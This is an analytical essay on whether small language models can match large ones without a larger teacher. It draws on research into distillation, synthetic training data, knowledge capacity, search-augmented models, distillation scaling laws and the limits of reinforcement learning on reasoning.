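Xiaomi trained MiMo's base model partly on synthetic reasoning data written by existing reasoning models. One version then went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, which makes MiMo look like the better case, but those existing models had already served as its teacher before the reinforcement learning began.

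The main objection to supposedly teacher-free results is that the base model may already have learned from a larger one, and this applies to many of them. Descriptions of experiments usually start with the base model and leave out anything it learned from a larger model. Establishing a model's provenance requires checking what text its base model was trained on and which models generated that text.

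Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft presented *rStar-Math* (2025) as proof that small models could rival OpenAI's o1 in mathematics without distillation from superior models. A small model writes a solution one step at a time, and each step contains an explanation and Python code. The program discards steps whose code fails to run, explores many continuations of the rest, and scores each step by how often it leads to a correct final answer. The best solutions become training data for the next version of the model, and a second small model learns to judge steps. Four rounds raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH benchmark from 58.8% to 90.0%, with the second model helping to choose among its answers.

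In the first round, however, the small model was too weak to generate good solutions, so the researchers trained it on solutions from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters. Without the judge's help, the small model's accuracy rose from about 59% to about 70% in that round and to about 78% over the next three. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from ordinary distillation. GPT-4 had also written some of the practice problems.

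An even earlier teacher was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters. Alibaba reports that it generated some of the mathematical text used to train the Qwen2.5-Math base models. VibeThinker-1.5B started from a model in the same family, so it also learned indirectly from this teacher.

*Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Akter and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using either general text alone or a mixture that was one-fifth reasoning data. After identical later stages, including reinforcement learning, the model trained on general text scored 13.2% on a programming test, while the one trained on the mixture scored 32.4%. A base model's training data therefore strongly affects what reinforcement learning can achieve with it. This holds whether or not a larger model wrote the reasoning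 data, but in practice one often did.

Defenders of small models can fairly argue that using a large model to develop a small one doesn't prove the large one was necessary. In *rStar-Math*, the small model kept improving for three rounds after the large one was no longer used, and ended up ahead of it on MATH even without the judge, by about 78% to 75%. The large model may only have saved time at the start. A weaker starting model with more attempts, or a set of easier problems, might have worked as well. Guan and colleagues didn't test these alternatives, so *rStar-Math* doesn't show whether the large model was needed.

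DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter counterexample is somewhat cleaner evidence, because its base model predates reasoning models. But that base model, too, was trained partly on mathematical text written by other Qwen2 models. The result shows that a small model can improve a good deal without a *reasoning* model to copy, but not that it can do without larger models altogether.

### Teachers no larger than their students

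A small model might also learn from another small model instead of a large teacher. This would contradict Karpathy's premise that only a model that already reasons well can rewrite web text into better training data.

Rewriting needs less ability than he assumed. Tramel, a researcher at NVIDIA, recounts an early test in which Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B rephrase web pages in four styles. Training on 85 billion tokens of the rephrased text worked about as well as training on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text. The rephrased pages kept the same facts but presented them more clearly and in more varied ways.

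A later project, BeyondWeb, varied the size of the model that did the rewriting. Text from a generator with 3 billion parameters was statistically indistinguishable in quality from that of one with 8 billion. With either, a student with 8 billion parameters needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match what it had learned from 180 billion tokens of an ordinary web collection. Using the smaller generator, the compute for writing the text and training on it came to

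2 × 3 billion × 23.2 billion + 6 × 8 billion × 23.2 billion ≈ 1.25 × 10²¹ FLOP

compared with 8.64 × 10²¹ FLOP for training on the web collection. The generator was less than half the size of its student, and the whole process still took about a seventh of the compute. A generator's own test scores hardly mattered either. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest scores of the models tried and wrote the best training text.

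Kang and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models to compare mixtures of training text. Models learned five to ten times faster when a third of the text was rephrased and the rest was ordinary web text. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text alone. They also found that generators much larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably write better training text.

These results show that a small model can make existing text easier to learn from. Tramel describes the generator's job as reformatting rather than reasoning. If the original page skips the hard steps of a proof, a small model that can't do the proof won't supply them. Karpathy's proposal requires text that demonstrates reasoning the web mostly leaves out, so the rephrasing studies are only indirect evidence for it.

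Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested reasoning more directly in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*. They compared solutions to mathematics problems from two of Google's models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, at equal compute. Since the smaller model uses a third as much compute per token, it could generate three solutions for every one from the larger model. The researchers kept the solutions that reached the known answer. The smaller model's set covered more of the problems and had more varied solutions, but more of them reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Even so, models trained on this set generally did better than models trained on the larger model's set. Even Gemma 2 27B did better when trained on the smaller model's solutions than on its own.

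Checking answers makes this possible. A generator that is only occasionally right is good enough if something else can pick out its correct attempts, and in mathematics a list of answers can do that. Where answers are hard to check, the argument for a stronger teacher remains. The experiment is also open to the provenance objection, because Google had distilled the small teacher, Gemma 2 9B, from a larger model, which is partly why the student could do without a large teacher.

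### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The claim that models must get larger before they can get smaller also implies that each advance in the most capable models should appear first in the biggest training run. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had just broken this pattern. GPT-5, released that August, was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5, released in February, but had probably used less training compute.

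Epoch's explanation was that reinforcement learning and other later stages of training had become a better use of compute than making the base model bigger. OpenAI could apply these stages to a smaller model and release it sooner. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so the comparison is an estimate. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, because the later stages would soon need more compute themselves.

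If Epoch was right, new capabilities don't always come from the largest training run. But GPT-5 was not a small model, and GPT-4.5, which came first, could have written some of its training data. So the comparison doesn't count against the idea that someone has to train a very large model at some point.

### What a clean test would require

To test whether a small model can do without larger ones, researchers would have to train it from scratch on text that no larger model had written. The simplest way is to use only web pages collected before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Any model used to filter the text, write problems or judge answers would have to meet the same condition. The small model would also need as much compute as the large-model route used in total, including training the teacher. For comparison, the researchers would have to distil a large model trained on the same text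 into a student of the same size, so that the two small models differed only in whether they had a teacher.

It would be hard to use this much compute well on a small model. Using DeepSeek-V3-Base's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a 7-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way would take about 79 trillion tokens, more than five times what DeepSeek used. Tramel cites work showing that the performance of ordinary dense models began to suffer after about four passes over the same text, so the run would need around 20 trillion tokens of distinct text written before chatbots. The alternatives are to spend much of the compute on reinforcement learning or to have the model generate more of its own training text.

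*Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford (Yang, 2026), takes the last of these routes. Yang finds pairs of related documents in a fixed collection and trains a model to write one when shown the other. The model then writes many new documents, and a fresh model trains on these together with the originals. None of the new text comes from an existing chatbot or other instruction-tuned model. At equal compute, adding the self-written text gives better results than repeating the original documents.

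The main model in the paper behind that chapter had 3 billion parameters and trained on up to a trillion tokens. It got a substantial part of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought. This is closer to a clean test than the reinforcement learning results are, because the synthetic data came from a known source no larger than the student. But the gains were in general language ability and simple question answering, and the paper did not compare the model with a student distilled from a large one. Small models have thus learned to solve puzzles and do basic language modelling without larger ones. In competition mathematics, where small models have made their most impressive gains, every result above involved a larger model at some stage of development.

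## The view that running a capability also takes scale

People who hold the third view argue that a small model can match a large one on a mathematics test without having the large model's capability. They think a student model can do only part of what its teacher can, and that common tests happen to measure that part. They add that a small model may need so many more tokens to reach an answer that it is no longer cheaper to run. If they are right, developers still need scale to use the whole capability once it exists.

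### How much a parameter can hold

The case for this view is strongest for facts. A model can't work out a stranger's date of birth from the other information it has stored, so it must store the date or look it up. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much such knowledge a model can store.

Nobody knows how much information real text contains, so they invented up to 20 million people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, all chosen at random. Random choices have a known information content. There were 200 possible birth cities, for example, so recording one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. With 67,200 possible dates, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, each person's details come to

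log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits

The researchers turned these details into short biographies and trained language models of many sizes on them from scratch. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored, and divided that by its number of parameters. The result was consistently about 2 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters can therefore store

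1 billion × 2 bits = 2 billion bits = 250 megabytes

which is enough for about 40 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters.

Real models probably store less, because reaching 2 bits per parameter requires seeing each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, it stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half. These results support Karpathy's point that messy web text wastes parameters, but even with clean data the models stored no more than about 2 bits per parameter.

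Later estimates differ. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random data, which has no patterns to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8. At those rates, a model with a billion parameters can store between 100 and 450 megabytes. The experiments measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But in all of them capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a student model a hundredth the size of its teacher can hold about a hundredth as many facts.

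*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested for the same limit in real models with 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token. This fits the earlier suggestion that R1 outperformed its 32-billion-parameter student because it could store more, not because it did more computation.

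Li also compared newer models with older ones of the same size and found no statistically significant gain in factual knowledge. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, but would have risen by about 1.3 if factual knowledge had improved as quickly as small models' performance on reasoning tests.

The design of the test explains some of the link with size. Li graded the questions using six models of increasing size and dropped any that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. Refusals also affect the scores, because a model gets no marks for declining to answer. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, and Li suspects that caution was mostly responsible. If newer open-weight models also decline more often, their scores may hide some progress. But the hidden progress would have to be very large for models to have improved as much on facts as on reasoning.

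### Looking facts up

Karpathy's reply is that a small model can look facts up, in which case the limit on storage hardly matters.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Search, Do not Guess*. They gave models a search tool and HotpotQA questions, which each require combining several facts. Small models searched less often than large ones, even though they know less, and made up answers instead.

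Ordinary distillation only partly fixed this. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the successful searches of a 32-billion-parameter teacher raised the student's score from 42.3 to 47.9, compared with the teacher's 60.3. The teacher had sometimes filled in a step from memory instead of searching, and the student copied this habit without having the same knowledge. The researchers then kept only examples in which the teacher had looked everything up, and removed those with phrases such as "I remember". Training on these examples brought the student to 57.6. Adding on-policy distillation brought it to 58.2, the same score as an 8-billion-parameter model without this training.

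So the reply works for fairly simple lookups, but less well for harder searches. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the relevant documents are hard to find, the best-trained student on HotpotQA scored 8.8 and the teacher 21.0. On Frames, another set of multi-step questions, the student scored 25.0 and the teacher 36.6.

Liu and colleagues think the small model's weakness is in finding information rather than reasoning about it. They took 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly and gave the small model the evidence the teacher had found. They report that its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%, so better searching would help a lot. But the small model still missed a quarter of the questions with the same evidence that the teacher had used to answer all of them. The 47.9% also matches the small model's score on the ordinary test, so the two percentages may come from different sets of questions.

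Searching also depends on knowledge and reasoning. A person looking for an obscure paper needs some idea of what it might be about and which results are worth opening. A model's confidence in its memory also needs to be accurate. Liu and colleagues had each model answer from memory the 5% of search queries it was most confident about. The large model lost 0.3 points, while the small ones lost 4.8 or 9.0 depending on their training. So even a cognitive core needs some knowledge, as Karpathy conceded, and these results suggest that the amount depends on how hard the search is.

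### From copied style to copied reasoning

Doubts about student models go back to 2023, when developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers and some claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of these answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

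Results on automatic tests were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after training, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Programming and problem-solving didn't improve either. The students had picked up ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student 81%. The raters, who weren't experts, had apparently mistaken confident and well-organised answers for correct ones.

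Narrower training worked better. Fine-tuning the larger model on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised its score to 27%. Few of these can have contained the answers to test questions, so the training probably helped the model use facts it already had. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data.

DeepSeek's distilled models show that this conclusion no longer holds for mathematics. The student models of 2023 were trained mostly on finished answers, which didn't show how ChatGPT had reached them. A reasoning trace shows the steps, and a student that learns to write its own can also check and correct its work. But DeepSeek also used far more data and much better base models. Its 800,000 samples amount to about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the largest dataset of 2023. Gudibande and colleagues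 had acknowledged that imitation might succeed with far more data or a stronger base model.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off. The model scored 77.1% with reasoning, using an average of 8,728 tokens, and 53.0% without it, using 1,943. A good part of the ability that seems to be stored in the parameters therefore depends on inference compute. But reasoning helps little with factual recall. In 30 pairs of models or settings that Li compared, it added 2.3 points on average and gave no benefit on the most obscure questions.

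### Very small students and long traces

If traces are so useful, one might expect the best teacher with the longest reasoning to produce the best student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that this fails for very small students. They used 7,500 mathematics problems and two teachers with 32 billion parameters each, one of which wrote long, reflective traces and the other short solutions. The table gives some of the students' average scores on five mathematics tests:

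| Student (Qwen2.5) | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The size of the teacher had a similar but weaker effect. Students with 7 billion parameters or more did better with a 72-billion-parameter teacher than with a 3-billion-parameter one, but the smallest student learned more from the smaller teacher. Researchers call this the capacity gap, in which a teacher can be too capable for a small student to learn from it well.

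In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) raise a serious objection to the experiment. They repeated it, also testing the students before training, and found that most had been better at mathematics before distillation. The original comparison therefore largely measured which data harmed the students less. The original experiment had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage on hard problems.

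Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose tasks on which students had more to learn and let each teacher contribute all its correct answers. Long traces put small students at a disadvantage in only two of the ten tasks where distillation helped. Small students were at a disadvantage more often when the teachers differed in size, in eight of eleven tasks. But where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's students.

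The amount of data seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy after training on 8,000 long traces. Its answers also became much longer, perhaps because it learned to imitate the look of long traces before it learned to reason in them. Models recovered with more examples, though larger ones recovered faster and more fully. Prior knowledge helps too, since Li and colleagues found a smaller handicap in models already specialised in mathematics. VibeThinker-1.5B started from such a model, which may be one reason it did so well.

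On-policy distillation doesn't fully remove small students' handicap. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), it raised every student's accuracy on a single attempt, but never above what the same student had achieved with many attempts before training. Smaller students also stayed further below their teacher. When they reasoned at length, their main problem was failing to reach an answer, though the answers they did reach were right more often than before. Distillation therefore seems to have mostly made students more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Very small students seem to need more data and careful preparation to learn from long traces, and even then may fall short. This looks more likely than a fixed limit at 3 billion parameters.

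### The cost of a solved problem

Small models use less compute per token, but users pay for answers. The fairest simple measure is

compute per solved problem = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens per attempt / share of problems solved

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, give the figures needed to work this out for 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5% of them. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, wrote 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%. The last two columns below follow from the formula:

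| Model | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Tokens per solved problem | FLOP per solved problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 116,200 | 540,000 | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 67.5% | 26,200 | 39,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Gemma-4-31B | 41.5% | 3,800 | 9,100 | 0.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The 9-billion-parameter model uses about half as much compute per token as the large Qwen model, but about seven times as much per solved problem. The true difference may be larger, because the formula leaves out the compute for referring back to earlier tokens, which tends to grow with the length of the text.

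The result depends heavily on the large model's design. If it used all 397 billion parameters for every token, it would need about three times as much compute per solved problem as the small one. A mixture of experts needs less compute because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, but it still needs enough memory to hold all of them, which is more than an ordinary laptop has.

Smaller models aren't always wordy. Google's Gemma-4-31B solved fewer problems than the large Qwen model but used less than half as much compute per problem solved. Training can also shorten a student's answers. Du and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with a length penalty to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1. Its average output on the mathematics problems fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, and its accuracy rose from 14.5% to 15.5%.

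The benchmark probably exaggerates how much models usually differ in token use, because Du and colleagues chose the problems on which it varied most. On easy questions, a small model may answer as briefly as a large one and be much cheaper. But the average cost per solved problem can also make a small model look better than it is, since the model may fail on some problems however many times it tries.

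### Beyond mathematics and programming

How much capability a small model seems to keep depends on the task. The table gives scores out of 100 for small and large models on different kinds of task. The first two rows compare Weibo's VibeThinker-3B with DeepSeek V3.2, and the next two compare a student model with its teacher.

| Task | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 94.3 (3 billion parameters) | 94.2 (671 billion) |
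| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 70.2 (3 billion) | 82.4 (671 billion) |
| Questions needing a few searches (HotpotQA) | 58.2 (1.7 billion) | 60.3 (32 billion) |
| Harder searches (BrowseComp-Plus) | 8.8 (1.7 billion) | 21.0 (32 billion) |
| Long web research (BrowseComp) | 27.5 (4 billion) | 84.4 (GPT-5.5, size undisclosed) |

The difference would be even clearer on a test of factual recall than on GPQA, which mixes knowledge with reasoning. If Li's trend of 16 points per tenfold increase in size holds for the two models in the first row, the smaller one would score about 37 points lower on his questions, even though the two are level in mathematics.

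The long-task figures in the last row come from different sources. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to research questions on the web. The model scored 71.3% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 27.5% on BrowseComp, where a question often requires reading more than 20 pages. For large models, *SearchArt* (2026) lists BrowseComp scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5, 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 79.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The models used different software to search and keep notes, so size explains only some of the gap.

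The small model's score depends a good deal on the software around it. The model often filled its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, before finishing, and it scored only 20.3% without the additional memory software. Better tools could therefore narrow the gap without more parameters. But BrowseComp tests the ability to look things up, so the low score is some evidence against the view that a search tool can make up for what a small model doesn't know.

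There is less evidence about unfamiliar problems. VibeThinker-3B did well on contest questions written after its training data, but contests reuse familiar kinds of problem, and it had practised those extensively. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) tested models on research-level mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting solved 15 problems, using about 320,000 tokens per solved problem. Kimi K2.6, another very large model, with open weights, used about 6.7 million. The comparison included no small models, so it remains unclear whether a student that matches its teacher on contest mathematics would solve any of these problems.

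## Whether a teacher makes a small model possible or only cheaper

Small models can learn some capabilities, such as competition mathematics, but they may need a large model as a teacher. If so, a small model without a teacher will fall short however long it trains. Otherwise, it will eventually learn the capability but use more compute than it would with a teacher. Comparing finished models can't settle the question, because each developer usually tries only one of the two approaches. Settling it requires many pairs of models that differ only in whether they had a teacher.

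### A law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained hundreds of such models, with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only by matching their teacher's probabilities.

The researchers scored each model by its average loss, −log p(next token), on text it had not seen. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10%. For ordinary training without a teacher, they fitted this law to 73 models:

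loss = 1.22 + (3,355 / N^0.408 + 18,186 / D^0.431)^0.452

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Increasing either lowers the loss, but never below 1.22, which represents the part of the text that no model could predict.

For distillation, they fitted a longer law to 697 runs:

student loss = T + T^(−2.549) × [1 + (T / (1.315 × S))^11.1]^(−47) × (2,243 / N^0.321 + 24,181 / D^0.637)^0.764

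T is the teacher's loss, and S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N and D now refer to the student. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation, which is the product of three factors:

- T^(−2.549) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.
- The factor in square brackets compares the two models as learners. It is close to 1 when the teacher is far better than the student could become alone, and falls towards 0 when the student is the stronger learner.
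- The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text.

In the law, only the teacher's loss matters, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if their losses are the same. By the ordinary law, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on about 900 billion tokens has the same loss as one with 7.75 billion parameters trained on 155 billion tokens. The smaller model takes more than twice as much compute to train, but it would be just as good a teacher. So even where a teacher helps, it has to predict text well, which takes compute but not necessarily a large model.

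### A worked example

Take a student with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens, and the teacher with 7.75 billion parameters. The ordinary law gives the teacher a loss of 2.0036, and gives the student a loss of 2.37 if it trains alone. With the teacher, the student's loss is

2.0036 + 0.170 × 0.713 × 2.257 ≈ 2.28

so the teacher clearly helps. The same calculation for longer training runs gives:

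| Tokens the student trains on | Loss from ordinary training | Loss with this teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| 1 trillion | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 4 trillion | 2.11 | 2.12 |
| No limit | 2.08 | 2.09 |

The fitted laws are accurate to about 1%, or 0.02 here, so the last three rows are effectively ties. The laws also extrapolate beyond the longest runs in the experiments. But the pattern matches Busbridge and colleagues' finding that a teacher gives the student a head start that disappears as training continues.

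The table leaves out the teacher's compute. By the usual rules of thumb, training this teacher takes about 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and running it over the student's 20 billion tokens takes another 0.3 × 10²¹. Training the student takes 0.1 × 10²¹. If the developer used all of this compute to train the student alone, the student could train on about 1.3 trillion tokens and reach a loss of 2.14 instead of 2.28.

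That comparison is a little unfair to distillation, because a sensible developer would spend less compute on the teacher and train the student on more text. Busbridge and colleagues searched for the best way to divide each compute budget. When the budget included training the teacher, ordinary training still produced the better student, except at very large budgets, where the two methods tied. When it also included running the teacher, the best teacher was usually only slightly larger than the student.

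"Distillation Scaling Laws" concludes that distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary training when there is enough data or compute. With less, distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and only while the student's training compute stays below a level that rises with the student's size. Ordinary training therefore catches up soonest for the smallest models, which people most often assume need a teacher.

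### When a better teacher makes a worse student

The capacity gap also appeared in these experiments, where a better teacher eventually stopped helping and then made some students worse. The law reproduces this because a better teacher lowers T but raises the penalty for imperfect imitation. For the example student trained on 20 billion tokens, the best teacher would have a loss of about 1.7 and bring the student's loss to 2.25. A teacher with a loss of 1.5 would raise the student's loss to 2.29. Both teachers are well beyond the range of the experiments, so these figures are only illustrative.

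Busbridge and colleagues prove that the gap can arise in a simple mathematical setting, where each model is a weighted sum of basic functions with a limited total weight. The teacher can use more functions than the student. Each function it adds that the student can't use leaves less weight for the functions they share, so the student learns a weaker version of those.

The same effect appeared in small neural networks on an artificial task. It occurred both with larger teachers and with teachers of the same size trained on more data. The gap therefore depends on how much more the teacher has learned than the student can learn, not just on their sizes.

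Some students that were larger than their teachers also beat them when trained on a moderate amount of text. With much more text, the students' loss rose until it matched the teachers'. Phi-4 had surpassed GPT-4o on some tests with the help of filtered answers, but these students learned only from the teacher's raw probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues don't explain why the students did better than their teachers.

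### From predicting text to solving problems

If ordinary training eventually reaches the same loss as distillation, a small model doesn't need a teacher, at least for predicting text. The model's size and design determine what it can represent, and distillation only changes how quickly training finds a good solution. For a model with 1 billion parameters, ordinary training catches up after a few trillion tokens, and developers already train small models on more than that. Larger models need more tokens to catch up, and there may not be enough good text. A teacher could then be necessary in practice, even if ordinary training would reach the same loss with enough data.

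It is less clear that this result applies to reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues used web text that is poorly suited to teaching reasoning, and most of their models scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the MMLU exam. They also tested only students that saw the teacher's full probabilities, whereas students of models such as R1 learn from finished text. The researchers expect their broader findings to hold for such students too, but say they can't be sure.

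There is a deeper difference in how the two kinds of training give feedback. A model that predicts text learns something from every token, however bad its prediction was. In fact, the loss −log p is largest when the model gave the right token a very low probability. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives no useful feedback on a problem when every attempt fails. If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that a group of 16, as in DeepSeek's run, contains at least one success is

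1 − (1 − p)^16

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 56%. It falls to 1.6% when the chance per attempt is one in a thousand, and to about 0.002% when it is one in a million. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. A reasoning trace from a teacher avoids this difficulty by giving the model a solution it would almost never have found itself.

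So more compute may help much less with learning by trial and error than with predicting text. A small model might need an impossible number of attempts to find a solution that it could easily learn from an example.

### Many attempts at each problem

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Each model got up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem will usually fail if it gets only one, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128.

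They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions did much better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems:

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
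| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made a 7-billion-parameter model almost three times as likely to solve a problem on the first try, but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues found the same overall pattern in programming and in problems with images.

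Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed problems that were easy to guess, and the pattern remained. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Programming answers are harder to guess because they have to pass a set of tests.

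Yue and colleagues attribute the result to the enormous number of possible texts. The programs that mastered Go by reinforcement learning could start from random play because each turn offers a limited number of moves. A language model can't usefully start from random text, so its training relies on outputs that its base model already makes likely. Most attempts that stray far from those outputs are nonsense and earn no reward.

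*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also tests DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given, which suggests that distillation taught it to solve problems the base model couldn't. But this was a single model, and Yue and colleagues didn't match the compute used for distillation and reinforcement learning.

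The distilled model may also have gained knowledge rather than new ways of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared DeepSeek's student with one trained only on the teacher's answers to questions the base model could already get right. It concluded that distillation helps a model solve more problems by adding knowledge the base model lacked. If so, a small model might get the same knowledge from ordinary text, and the teacher would be less essential than Yue and colleagues' result suggests.

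Whether reinforcement learning discovers a capability depends on what counts as having one. If one success in 256 attempts is enough, the base model already had the capability, and reinforcement learning discovered nothing. But a model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only if something else can pick out the correct answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* distinguishes the presence of a correct answer among many attempts from the performance of the whole system. For most users, a small model gains a capability when it becomes reliable, and reinforcement learning can make it reliable without a teacher.

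### Longer training, easier steps and a little help

Other researchers have found cases where reinforcement learning does more than improve reliability. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL expanded what a model could solve on tasks it had initially done poorly on, particularly puzzles with letters on a grid. ProRL trained for much longer than most earlier work. But it started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the result isn't evidence that a small model can do this without a teacher.

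*RL Grokking Recipe* tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on a family of synthetic programming puzzles. At first, the model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. The training began by giving credit for partly correct programs, so the model could learn from attempts that would otherwise have counted as failures. Larger models had helped to train this one too, but no teacher showed it solutions during the reinforcement learning. The result refutes the idea that reinforcement learning can never go beyond what the base model can do. However, it covers only one narrow family of puzzles, and few real problems make partial credit so easy to give.

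The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. The runs in the Omni-MATH table lasted at most 450 steps, while DeepSeek's lasted more than 10,000. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would overtake the base model. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages. At first it mostly strengthens solutions the model already favours, which narrows the range of solutions it produces. Later it can raise the probability of rarer and better ones. However, the fact that a model solves fewer problems after 450 steps isn't evidence that it would have solved more after 10,000.

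Some results from 2026 still support the original finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from better answer formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. These were easy problems, so the result is little evidence of whether a small model can learn to solve hard ones.

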